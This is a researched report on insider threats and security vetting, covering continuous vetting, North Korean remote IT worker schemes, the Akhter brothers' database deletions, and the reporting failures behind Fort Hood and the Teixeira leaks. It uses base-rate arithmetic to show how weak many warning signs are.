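According to Federal News Network, the complaint alleged that USIS dumped cases to maximise its revenue and profit. The Office of Personnel Management, which bought the investigations, also gave the company $11.7 million in performance awards from 2008 to 2010 (The Washington Times, 2014). These bonuses were partly for speed, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Officials could easily count the files and see how quickly they arrived, but they could not easily tell whether anyone at USIS had read them first. They had also hired USIS to review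 other contractors' investigations.

This is another case of hidden action, this time by the company hired to do the screening. Mistakes rarely expose a careless screener, because most applicants are honest and would have passed a careful investigation too.

USIS and its parent company, Altegrity, settled with the government in 2015. They gave up their claim to at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, and the government released them from liability, according to the Justice Department statement in beSpacific's *U.S. Investigations Services Agrees to Forego at Least $30 Million*. That is about $45 for each of the 665,000 files. The settlement was part of Altegrity's bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Firm That Vetted Snowden Reaches $30 Million Settlement with U.S*. The government may therefore not have been able to get much more.

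### Replacing reinvestigations with automated checks

In 2018 the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of vetting across all federal agencies. Its main change is continuous vetting, in which computers check records about cleared staff all the time instead of every few years. The checks cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it would enrol many more contractor employees in Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps people's fingerprints on file and sends an alert if police arrest them.

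David Cattler, then head of DCSA, said in December 2024 that the agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting (Defense One, 2025). At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that 78 per cent of the whole vetted workforce, which includes many people without clearances, was enrolled. The council still rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

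The number of alerts has grown quickly. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, reports that officials had to review about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal year 2023 and over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Many of these alerts concern matters that someone has already reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 new alerts needing action per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, four million enrolled people would generate about 45,000 such alerts a quarter.

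An alert is better evidence than a failed polygraph in one respect, because it usually concerns something that really happened, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. But it is weak evidence that the person will betray anyone. If one in 1,000 of the four million people were a serious threat, and all 4,000 of them triggered a new alert in the same quarter, more than 90 per cent of the 45,000 alerts would still be about other people.

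Investigators have to follow up the more serious alerts, and they are falling behind. The backlog of these cases at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the agency has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned.

Agencies may also fail to act on what vetting turns up. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on an inspector general's findings about the Department of Homeland Security. The department disputes any suggestion that these employees held national security posts for years without proper vetting.

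### What the checks cannot see

Continuous vetting would probably have detected Alexis's arrests in Georgia and Texas if the local police had shared their records. An adjudicator could then have reconsidered his clearance years before 2017. Continuous vetting would probably still have missed his breakdown in Newport, because the police there never arrested him and the other evidence was in hotel logs and conversations. Automated checks depend on someone creating a record and putting it in a database that the government searches, so they cannot replace colleagues who report their concerns. The case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who leaked classified documents online, later confirmed this.

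Checks for new events can also miss an old lie. In October 2026 David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to wire fraud. He had invented secret programmes to obtain about 300 gold bars and four luxury properties in Florida, and his fraud cost the government about $194 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Ex-CIA official with gold, cash stash pleads guilty to fraud* reports that he held a Top Secret clearance and told a foreign official about a secret American source.

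Court documents show that Rush had lied about his education and career before he joined the CIA. He claimed a bachelor's degree from Clemson University and a master's from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Boston 25 News' *Former CIA official pleads guilty in case involving $40M in gold bars* reports that investigators found he had attended neither. He also said he had been a Navy pilot, but although he had served in the Navy, he was never a pilot. An investigator could have checked all of this with the two universities and the Navy.

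The CIA hired Rush in 2009 and promoted him to senior executive. He presumably passed the agency's polygraph too. It is not publicly known whether investigators failed to check his claims or someone overlooked the results, and several CIA and FBI employees were on leave in October during an inquiry into what happened. The lies may have helped him later, since prosecutors said in a court filing that he "manufactured personal bona fides to create confidence in his directions". They also accused him of claiming tens of thousands of dollars for military leave after he left the Navy in 2015. The government could have discovered this by comparing its own records.

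### Late computers and long queues

Vetting also creates a security risk, because the files describe people's debts, foreign contacts and past mistakes. In 2015 two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. The next year the Pentagon began building a replacement system, National Background Investigation Services, which it planned to finish in 2019.

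The new system is still unfinished, and the Pentagon now hopes to complete development in 2027. Czyz reports that the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on running the old ones up to fiscal year 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies surveyed for a May 2025 GAO report said the delays had disrupted their move to continuous vetting.

In February 2026 GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The managers had not identified the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay would hold up the whole project, and had not analysed the risk of further delays. They replied that defining a critical path would misrepresent their flexible way of working. Nine days after GAO published this exchange, DCSA hired the consultants KPMG to produce a schedule with a critical path and a risk analysis, according to a contract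 notice in SAM Daily (2026).

Applicants still wait a long time, though less than they did. In early 2025, a first Top Secret clearance took 206 days on average, against a goal of 114. A year later, the Performance Accountability Council put the average for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, at 148 days, against a goal of 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For the investigation stage alone, the council's average in spring 2026 was 67 days without those cases and 82 days with them.

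The queue at DCSA is also growing again. It rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the end of June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplemental figures, although the council's main report for the same quarter gives 121,000. One cause is the influx of continuous vetting alerts.

To cope with the delays, agencies let about 80 per cent of those being vetted start work after a preliminary decision, based on their form, their fingerprints and a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain, because only about half the agencies supplied data. Quick checks can be useful, as when a search of FBI records exposed the arrest that Alexis had left off his form. But the search didn't show that he had used a gun. That was in a police report, which even the full investigation never obtained.

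## North Korean IT workers: hiring people who are not who they say they are

Clearance investigators know whose past they are examining, but a company that has met a new hire only on video calls may not know who that person is. North Korea has exploited this by placing thousands of programmers in remote jobs under false names. Most of their pay goes to the North Korean state, and American officials say the money helps fund nuclear weapons and missiles.

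### How the scheme works

The worker first needs an identity that will pass an employer's checks. Some invent one, but the FBI warned in October 2026 that most of the names and addresses workers give belong to other people, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Helpers in the target country open accounts on job sites, set up front companies to make a CV look credible, supply altered documents, and coach applicants for interviews or attend in their place, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

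A successful applicant then needs a company laptop, which an American employer will normally send only to an American address. The helper therefore runs a laptop farm, usually a private home where computers from several employers are left on so that people abroad can control them. Matthew Knoot ran one in Nashville in 2022 and 2023. According to the Justice Department, companies sent laptops addressed to "Andrew M." to his home, and Knoot logged on and installed remote desktop software without permission. A North Korean in China then did the work, while the employers believed Andrew M. was doing it in Nashville. Some farms also use KVM devices, which plug into a computer and let someone far away use its keyboard, screen and mouse.

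Helpers often handle the wages too. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, received workers' salaries in her own bank accounts, forged payroll cheques in the stolen names and sent money abroad, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90 per cent of what the workers earn. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* reports that the largest operator is probably the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department.

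The scheme also harms the people whose names the workers use, because employers report the wages to the tax authorities under their names. Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman's victims incurred tax liabilities for money they had never earned. One victim could not get unemployment benefit because a North Korean worker was using the victim's Social Security number.

### How many companies have hired them

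Chapman's case is one of the largest to reach court. The workers she helped used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and one of the five biggest television networks. They also applied to two US government agencies, mostly without success. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

In April 2026 two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received sentences of nine and nearly eight years for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in Ohio, two of them Americans. It also said FBI agents had searched more than 40 known or suspected laptop farms in Texas and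 seized about 187 devices.

| Case | American companies | Revenue | Revenue per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | 309 | over $17 million | about $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang, New Jersey | over 100 | over $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Ohio indictment (not yet tried) | over 70 | about $3 million | about $43,000 |

The sums in the last column, calculated from the two columns before it, are well below an American programmer's annual pay, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months. Employers may have dismissed some of the workers quickly, but many of the jobs may have been short contracts, since the FBI (2025) describes contract IT work as a common way for these workers to get hired.

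Court cases cover only the workers investigators have found. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI with the Texas searches, identified an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. A CrowdStrike executive thinks these are a small part of the total. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but American officials also say the threat is growing.

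Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024 and that attempts were rising by 27 per cent a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*. At that rate, attempts would multiply by about 2.6 in a year. Amazon did not prove that these applicants were North Korean, and some of the growth may come from better detection. The company also cannot count those who got through.

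### Why ordinary checks pass these applicants

A background check compares a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number with official records. If a North Korean programmer applies using the identity of a real American with no criminal record, the check will correctly come back clean, but it doesn't establish that the person in the video interview is that American.

KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* (2024) describes how the company, which trains other firms' staff to recognise online fraud, unknowingly hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer for its AI team. Four video interviews, a background check and reference checks all failed to reveal the worker's false identity. The worker's new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 detected this by monitoring the device, and reports that it lost no data.

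The FBI advises employers to check identity documents for spelling mistakes and to contact former employers and schools directly, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025). A call to a university would have exposed David Rush, the CIA official who invented his degrees, and would also expose an invented applicant. A call is much less useful against a stolen identity, because the university will confirm that the real owner of the name graduated.

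In-person meetings are harder to fake, but some applicants have tried. According to VOA, the Ohio indictment alleges that conspirators abroad told a helper to hire an actor for an in-person interview, and to use a stolen credit card to pay for the advertisements recruiting actors. One fake employee avoided using a video camera by submitting a form supposedly signed by a psychologist. The FBI also warns that the workers pay Americans in financial difficulty to give fingerprints and urine samples on their behalf. The fingerprint check then finds no criminal record because it is run on the American's prints, and the American has no record.

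AI tools have made the earlier stages easier. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026) that these schemes often begin with AI-generated profiles, and The Independent's *Amazon says over 1,800 North Koreans blocked from applying for jobs* also lists AI tools among the methods. The technical interview tests only skill, and many of the North Korean workers are good programmers who can pass it honestly. A weaker programmer could now get answers from a chatbot off camera and keep using it to write code after being hired, so the interview may no longer show even that the candidate can program.

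### Good work is weak evidence of loyalty

According to Holland & Knight, these workers perform their assigned duties once hired. The North Korean state wants their wages, and a worker who keeps missing deadlines will lose the job. Someone who plans to steal data also has reason to work well, because staying longer usually brings more access. Good work is therefore direct evidence of competence, but not of good intentions.

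A rough calculation like the one for the polygraph shows how little an employer learns from a programmer's good work. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest programmers and 70 per cent of impostors get a good review after their first year. These figures are invented, but any two that are close together give a similar result. A good review multiplies the odds that someone is an impostor by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 113. A manager who had doubts about a new hire should have almost the same doubts after a good review. Good work would be strong evidence of honesty only if impostors found it difficult to do.

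Good behaviour also depends on what a person stands to lose. A North Korean worker has a reason to behave well while employed, but loses it when fired. According to Help Net Security, the FBI reports that some workers made death threats against former managers and their families after being fired, and that some threatened to leak company data unless paid. An employer could have learned little from years of good work about how such a worker would behave after being fired.

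Employers who hired these workers gave unknown people access to their systems and sent money to a government under sanctions, even if they got the work they paid for. Some of the workers copied sensitive personal data while they were employed, and in isolated cases they tried to extort the people whose data they had taken.

### What stronger checks would cost

The simplest remedy is to make every new employee come to an office, show a passport and collect the laptop there. The conspirators could still send an actor, but they would have to find and pay one for each job, and police could arrest the actor. The requirement would mostly burden honest applicants. Companies often hire remotely because the people they want live far away, so somebody has to pay for the journey, and a good candidate may accept a faster offer. One visit is also weak evidence of who will be using the laptop six months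 later.

An employer could instead compare the worker's face or fingerprints with a stored copy at every login. This would make it harder for one person to be hired and another to do the work, though a helper sitting beside the laptop could still help them pass the check. The employer would also have to store biometric data on all its staff, which hackers could steal, as they stole vetting files from the Office of Personnel Management. Staff can't replace a stolen fingerprint as they would a password.

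The FBI suggests that people place a "Self-Lock" on their identity through E-Verify, a government service that employers use to check whether someone may work in the United States. The lock is meant to stop others from using their identity to get a job. But people have to know about it before a thief uses their name, and many private employers do not use E-Verify.

Device checks are less intrusive. A company can search its laptops for remote desktop software, or compare a laptop's location with the employee's address. But a KVM device can work without extra software on the laptop, and a laptop in a farm is at the American address the employer has on file. When agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, organised with notes recording the company and identity for each. Together the laptops were clearly suspicious, but each employer could normally see only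 its own. To notice that many companies' laptops were at the same address, employers would have to pool their delivery addresses, which would reveal where their staff live.

Stricter screening can also harm honest foreign applicants. Amazon uses an AI model to look for connections to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications and geographical inconsistencies, and human reviewers verify its findings. An honest engineer who studied at one of those institutions, or who applies while visiting family abroad, could look suspicious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a filter flags 90 per cent of the impostors and 5 per cent of the honest applicants. If the employer rejected everyone the filter flagged, without checking further, it would turn away 495 honest people along with 90 impostors.

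American employers who demand extra documents only from people who seem foreign also risk breaking discrimination law. Such selective checks would do little to stop the impostors, who usually claim to be American. Checking everyone the same way is fairer and probably works better, but it costs more.

Unlike polygraph examiners, employers checking identity can follow a weak test with a much stronger one, because an honest applicant whom the filter flags can usually prove their identity by showing a passport in person. No similar test exists for loyalty, and some dangerous applicants give their real names.

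### The Akhter brothers, who used their own names

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter are twins who worked as engineers for Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. In 2015 both pleaded guilty to fraud and hacking conspiracies, including a plan to gain secret access to State Department computers while Sohaib worked there as a contractor. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months in prison, and Sohaib to two years. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024.

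Opexus had checked both men's backgrounds, but only for the previous seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The convictions were more than eight years old. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years, which would have been long enough to find the convictions when it hired the brothers but would miss them today. An internet search of the brothers' names would have found the convictions at any time, because the case had been widely reported. But looking further back also excludes people who committed a crime long ago and have behaved well since.

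The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a customer that insures bank deposits, eventually found the convictions through a background check it required before letting Sohaib work with its data, and then warned Opexus about both brothers, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Sohaib said Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get certain clearances. They never came through, and the company kept moving him from task to task.

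Opexus fired the twins in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives this timeline:

- **4:50 pm:** Opexus fires both brothers and disables Sohaib's account, but leaves Muneeb's open.
- **4:55 pm:** Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells him so.
- **4:56 pm:** Muneeb blocks other users from a government database and deletes it.
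- **4:59 pm:** He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs.
- **5:52 pm:** By now he has deleted about 96 databases, or one every 35 seconds.
- **6:22 pm:** He starts copying 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to a USB drive.

According to the indictment, the brothers also asked the AI tool for help when they did not know the database commands they needed. Opexus helped its customers restore data, but its own investigation found that some was permanently lost.

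Sohaib had abused his access before he was fired, though he told Bloomberg that "we did good work at Opexus", and that may be true of much of what he did. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, on 1 February he looked up the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and gave it to Muneeb. Someone then used it to get into the complainant's email. Opexus dismissed the brothers because of their old convictions, not because of this.

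Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb later sent handwritten letters from prison trying to withdraw the plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegally possessing firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

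The late background check created a danger of its own, because the brothers already had access when they learned they were about to lose it. Employers can avoid this by closing every account before the dismissal meeting begins. Many dislike doing so because most people who lose their jobs are honest and will resent being treated like suspects. Closing named accounts may not be enough if staff also share a password, which the company has to change each time one of them leaves. Sohaib, who was not a neutral witness, alleged in an email to government customers after his dismissal that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to reach the databases.

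Opexus could also have limited the damage, without knowing about the brothers' past, by requiring a second person to approve the deletion of any government database. Muneeb could not then have deleted one alone, even with his account still open. The rule would have failed only if the second person had been willing to help him, as his brother might have been.

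## Fort Hood and the Teixeira leaks: warning signs that colleagues did not pass on

People who work beside an insider often know things that no background check or database would reveal, as Aaron Alexis's managers did before the Navy Yard shooting. Colleagues can also notice what monitoring software misses. In a 2019 study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Jaros and colleagues studied people who had taken sensitive material from their workplaces and found that 73 per cent had not used technology to do it. The most common method was to hide the material in a bag or clothing, and eleven people had memorised it.

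Organisations therefore ask staff to report worrying behaviour by their colleagues. This failed before the mass shooting at Fort Hood in 2009 and during Teixeira's large leak of secrets in 2022 and 2023. In both cases people had noticed that something was wrong, including some of those in charge.

### What Nidal Hasan's colleagues saw

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army major and psychiatrist, opened fire on soldiers at Fort Hood, a base in Texas, killing 13 people and wounding 32. He had trained from 2003 to 2007 at Walter Reed, a large Army hospital in Washington, then spent two years on a fellowship at the military's medical university. Early in his training he openly questioned whether he could fight other Muslims. One supervisor twice tried to persuade him to leave the Army, and the two of them looked without success for a way he could qualify as a conscientious objector.

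In 2007 Hasan had to give a talk on a psychiatric subject to graduate. His draft consisted almost entirely of references to the Koran and contained no medical terms. It suggested that revenge might be a defence for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warned that Muslims in the American forces might kill their fellow soldiers. His superiors made him revise it and then passed him. That August he gave a class presentation on whether the war on terror was a war on Islam, and the instructor stopped it after two minutes because other students protested. Classmates also heard him justify suicide bombing and say that his religion took precedence over the Constitution.

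Some of these classmates did report him to their superiors. An instructor and a colleague each called him a "ticking time bomb". In the Senate inquiry's report, *A Ticking Time Bomb*, Lieberman and Collins (2011) concluded that the Defense Department had enough evidence to discipline or discharge him.

Hasan was also bad at his job. The directors of both his training programmes ranked him in the bottom quarter, and he sometimes failed to turn up for work or answer calls while on duty. But his official evaluation for 2007–08 placed him "among the better" fellows in his field. It also praised his work on Islam for its "extraordinary potential to inform national policy and military strategy", and the Army promoted him to major.

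### Why his superiors did not act

Much of the public discussion of Fort Hood blamed political correctness and individual failings. The political scientist Amy Zegart instead looked for causes in the organisations, according to *The Fort Hood Terrorist Attack* (2012), CISAC's announcement of a talk at Stanford University. Bunn and Sagan draw on her research to describe several reasons why an officer worried about Hasan might still have done nothing.

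Removing an officer as a security risk was slow and laborious, and whoever began the process would have had to see it through. The Army also wanted to keep psychiatrists. It gave Hasan the fellowship because he was the only Army applicant and it feared losing the place if nobody filled it.

Another reason was the Army's record-keeping. Each base held a detailed file on an officer but destroyed it when he moved on, so nobody could follow his behaviour from one post to the next. The evaluation that did travel with him consisted mainly of yes-or-no judgements and a rating of his suitability for promotion. The Army was short of mid-ranking officers, so superiors were under pressure not to give poor ratings.

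Officers at Walter Reed also knew that Hasan would soon leave for Fort Hood, and that they would not have to deal with him again if they raised no objection to the move. Soldiers say a weak colleague has been "packaged for export" when he is given good reviews so that another command will take him. The officer who assigned Hasan to Fort Hood told an officer there, "you're getting our worst". Some of his superiors had a more respectable motive, since they thought he would be safer at a large base where other psychiatrists could monitor him.

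It is harder to judge how much the fear of seeming prejudiced mattered. One of the officers who had complained about Hasan believed that others kept quiet for fear of a discrimination complaint. None of the superiors gave this as their own reason, though they might not have admitted such a fear to investigators. One said he thought Hasan was devout but not extreme, and that the Army would have accepted similar remarks about another religion. Others cited academic freedom, or thought Hasan could help them understand Muslim soldiers.

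These explanations had some basis, since a Muslim officer can be troubled by a war against other Muslims without being disloyal, and military psychiatrists have good reason to study such conflicts. But Hasan went much further when he justified suicide bombing to a room full of officers.

Zegart and the Senate inquiry broadly agree about what went wrong, but her account is not independent of the inquiry. According to CISAC's *U.S. National Security Faces Challenges from Insider Threats and Organizational Rigidity*, she worked from declassified investigations by the military, the FBI and Congress, including Lieberman and Collins's Senate inquiry.

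### The emails to Anwar al-Awlaki

The FBI had separate evidence about Hasan. In late 2008 he began writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in Yemen whose lectures had turned up in several terrorism cases. The Joint Terrorism Task Force in San Diego, an FBI-led unit with agents from several agencies, was investigating al-Awlaki and saw the first messages. Its staff looked Hasan up in a military database and misread "comm. officer", short for commissioned officer, as communications officer.

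On 7 January 2009 San Diego asked the Washington task force to look into Hasan. Washington did not assign the request until 25 February, when it chose an investigator on loan from a Defense Department agency that mostly deals with fraud and waste. The investigator had 90 days to do the work, but started on the last day and finished in four hours. He established that Hasan was a doctor, found no mention of him in the FBI's files on other cases, and read his Army evaluations. The evaluations praised Hasan's research on Islamic extremism, so the investigator concluded that the emails were part of that research.

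The investigator in Washington decided not to interview Hasan's colleagues because he thought the interviews might expose San Diego's investigation of al-Awlaki and damage Hasan's career. The second concern was legitimate, since the FBI's rules required investigators to use the least intrusive means. But the agent in San Diego thought the inquiry was "slim", and asked a colleague to make the complaint so that the FBI would not "look like the heavy". Washington defended its decision, and the San Diego agent never took the dispute to headquarters.

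By then the San Diego office had seen twelve more messages from Hasan and two replies from al-Awlaki, but had not connected them with the first ones. The agent there assumed that the Washington office would search the message database itself. But the investigator in Washington had no access to the database and did not know it existed, and he expected San Diego to send him anything new.

If the investigator had called two or three of Hasan's classmates, he would have learned that the evaluations were false. He could then have told the Army about Hasan's emails to al-Awlaki, which it did not know about. Lieberman and Collins concluded that the Defense Department and the FBI together had enough information to detect Hasan's radicalisation, although neither knew when, where or how he would attack. They acknowledged that evidence can look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Officers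 who had heard Hasan defend suicide bombers had kept promoting him, so it is also unclear what the Army would have done with the emails, although they were much harder to explain away than a bad presentation.

Bunn and Sagan warn managers of nuclear plants not to assume they would have noticed someone like Hasan. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. He called colleagues who were not Muslims "infidels" and told some members of his union, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The plants' rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. Police in Yemen arrested Mobley in 2010 over alleged links with al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants, so a report about his views would have been accurate but would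 not necessarily have prevented an attack.

### Jack Teixeira and the supervisors who told him to stop

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him a Top Secret clearance and access to networks that held intelligence reports he did not need for his work. He shared what he found with friends on Discord, an online chat service, first by typing out passages and later by posting photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

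Teixeira's superiors had caught him reading intelligence several times. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on it, and his superiors told him to stop. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. They again ordered him to stop his "deep dives", and suggested that he could retrain for an intelligence job. In January 2023 a supervisor saw him reading material unrelated to his work. His superiors recorded all three incidents in memos, but he kept his access.

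The Air Force's inspector general, who investigated the unit separately from the criminal case, found that a few people knew more about this behaviour than they reported. Some deliberately held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists this deliberate silence and the unit's poor security culture as the main contributing factors. The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking anything, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*.

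The unit's rules made it easier for colleagues to stay silent. Guidance on reporting security incidents was inconsistent, and people confused having access to a classified system with needing to know what was on it. Nobody properly supervised the night shift. The unit also had not received the results of the field investigation for Teixeira's clearance.

Starting in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for neglecting their duties. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing, and two other commanders whom the Air Force had already suspended lost their posts permanently. The Air Force also gave the intelligence group's work to other units.

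### Two kinds of silence

Hasan's classmates and instructors knew his views but not his plans, and Teixeira's superiors saw him gathering information but not what he did with it. In each case, the people who knew most would also have had to deal with the consequences of a formal report. Hasan's superiors would have had to start a long removal procedure and find another psychiatrist, so it was easier to transfer him to another base. Teixeira's superiors would have brought security officials into their own unit, so it was easier to give him one more warning.

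Teixeira's superiors had an easier decision than Hasan's. Teixeira had no good reason to read the reports, whatever his motives, so they did not have to establish whether he was disloyal. They could have asked security officials to restrict what he could open, or to record what he opened, and let him keep his job. The Army had no comparable remedy for Hasan, who did not need secret files to attack the base. It would have had to judge how dangerous he was and perhaps remove him.

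Written records also failed in both cases. Hasan's superiors left their doubts out of the evaluations that other people would read, while Teixeira's superiors recorded theirs in memos that they kept in the unit. One Air Force reform since the leaks is to make sure that, when someone transfers, the old unit hands over security information and the new unit confirms receiving it. This would have helped with Hasan, because Fort Hood never received his detailed file from Walter Reed.

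### Why 97 per cent is less impressive than it sounds

Cases like these suggest that most insiders show warning signs before they act. Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University appear to have confirmed this in their 2008 study of computer sabotage, which also linked most attacks to a bad event at work. According to Bunn and Sagan, 97 per cent of the saboteurs in the study had worried their supervisors or colleagues before they attacked, and their organisations had ignored the behaviour.

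This figure has the same limitation as the one about bad events at work, because the study included only known saboteurs. An employer needs to know what share of the people who behave worryingly will turn out to be saboteurs, which depends on how many harmless employees behave the same way.

Suppose that 10 of an organisation's 10,000 staff are insiders who intend harm, and that 97 per cent of them show some worrying behaviour. If 5 per cent of the harmless staff show it too, colleagues who report everyone they should will report about 10 insiders and 500 harmless people. By the same reasoning as for the polygraph, about 2 per cent of those reported will be insiders. The result changes a great deal if the behaviour is rarer among harmless staff:

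| Harmless staff who show the behaviour | Harmless people reported | Chance that someone reported is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 91% |

Being rude to a manager probably belongs in the top row, and defending suicide bombing to a class of military officers belongs near the bottom. A report that someone defended suicide bombing deserves an immediate response, even though most reports are about harmless people. But few insiders do anything so extreme. If only one of the ten insiders and one harmless person did, half of the people reported would be insiders, but the other nine insiders would go unnoticed.

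Spies are rarer in reality than in this example. American courts have convicted more than 200 people of spying since the Second World War, out of more than 20 million who held clearances. That is about one in 100,000, not counting spies who were never caught. At that rate, if 5 per cent of harmless staff showed the behaviour, only about one in 5,000 of the people reported would be a spy.

The figure of 97 per cent may also be too high for insiders in general. After an attack, colleagues search their memories for signs of trouble and are likely to find some. Saboteurs who hid their anger may be missing from the sample, because investigators can more easily identify one who has been quarrelling with his boss. Many saboteurs also act out of a grievance, whereas a spy who wants to keep his access has good reason to seem content.

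### Getting people to report

A 2003 study for PERSEREC by Wood and Marshall-Mies, which Bunn and Sagan cite, found that staff systematically under-report signs of security problems in their colleagues. They may feel loyal to a colleague, worry that he will lose his job, or fear that he or his friends will retaliate. If many people have seen the same behaviour, each may assume that someone else has reported it. Many staff also do not know what to report, whom to tell, or what will happen afterwards.

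Some of these problems are easy to fix. An employer can train staff with realistic examples and name one person to receive reports. It can also shorten the list of things to report, since Wood and colleagues advised in 2005 that a short list can work better than a long one. This fits the arithmetic, as long as the list keeps the behaviours that are rare among harmless staff.

A confidential channel protects people from retaliation, but it also protects a colleague who makes a malicious report. So it is usually better for the person who receives the report to know who made it and to keep the name from everyone else. An investigator can then ask what the witness saw. If the report is anonymous, there is nobody to ask, and the accused employee may never learn enough to explain what happened.

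Offering help instead of punishment probably matters more. Teixeira's colleagues held back because they expected an overreaction, and Alexis's managers told themselves that they were protecting his privacy. People will report a friend more readily if they expect the friend to be offered a conversation, advice about debt or time off. An employer cannot honestly promise that nobody will lose access because of a report, since Alexis should have lost his in August 2013. But it can promise to keep people on full pay while it suspends their access and investigates, and to restore access quickly if there was nothing to worry about.

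Staff also need to see that someone acts on their reports. The officers who complained about Hasan watched the Army promote him, which must have discouraged them from complaining again. But the person who made a report often has no right to know the outcome, because it may involve someone's illness or divorce. An employer can at least confirm that it looked into the report, and publish each year how many reports it received and what it did about them.

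Every measure that encourages reporting will also bring in more reports about harmless people, because many of the signs are ambiguous. Someone with slurred speech and an unsteady walk may be drunk, or may have diabetes and need sugar. An employee who opens files outside his job may be stealing them, or may want to learn how the organisation works. Teixeira's superiors presumably assumed he wanted to learn when they suggested that he retrain. At the CIA, the report about Aldrich Ames's spending sounded much like an earlier one about an innocent colleague, and the agency could distinguish the two cases only by checking financial records.

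False reports also affect some groups more than others. After Fort Hood, Lieberman and Collins criticised the Defense Department for treating the attack as workplace violence or general extremism. They wanted it to train staff to recognise violent Islamist extremism and distinguish it from the peaceful practice of Islam. Otherwise, they argued, officers would avoid applying the general rules. Clear guidance might well have helped Hasan's superiors. But if a list of warning signs singles out one religion, colleagues will report followers of that religion more often for the same behaviour, and those followers may become less willing to talk to their superiors at all. A rule against justifying attacks on fellow soldiers would have applied to Hasan without mentioning his faith.

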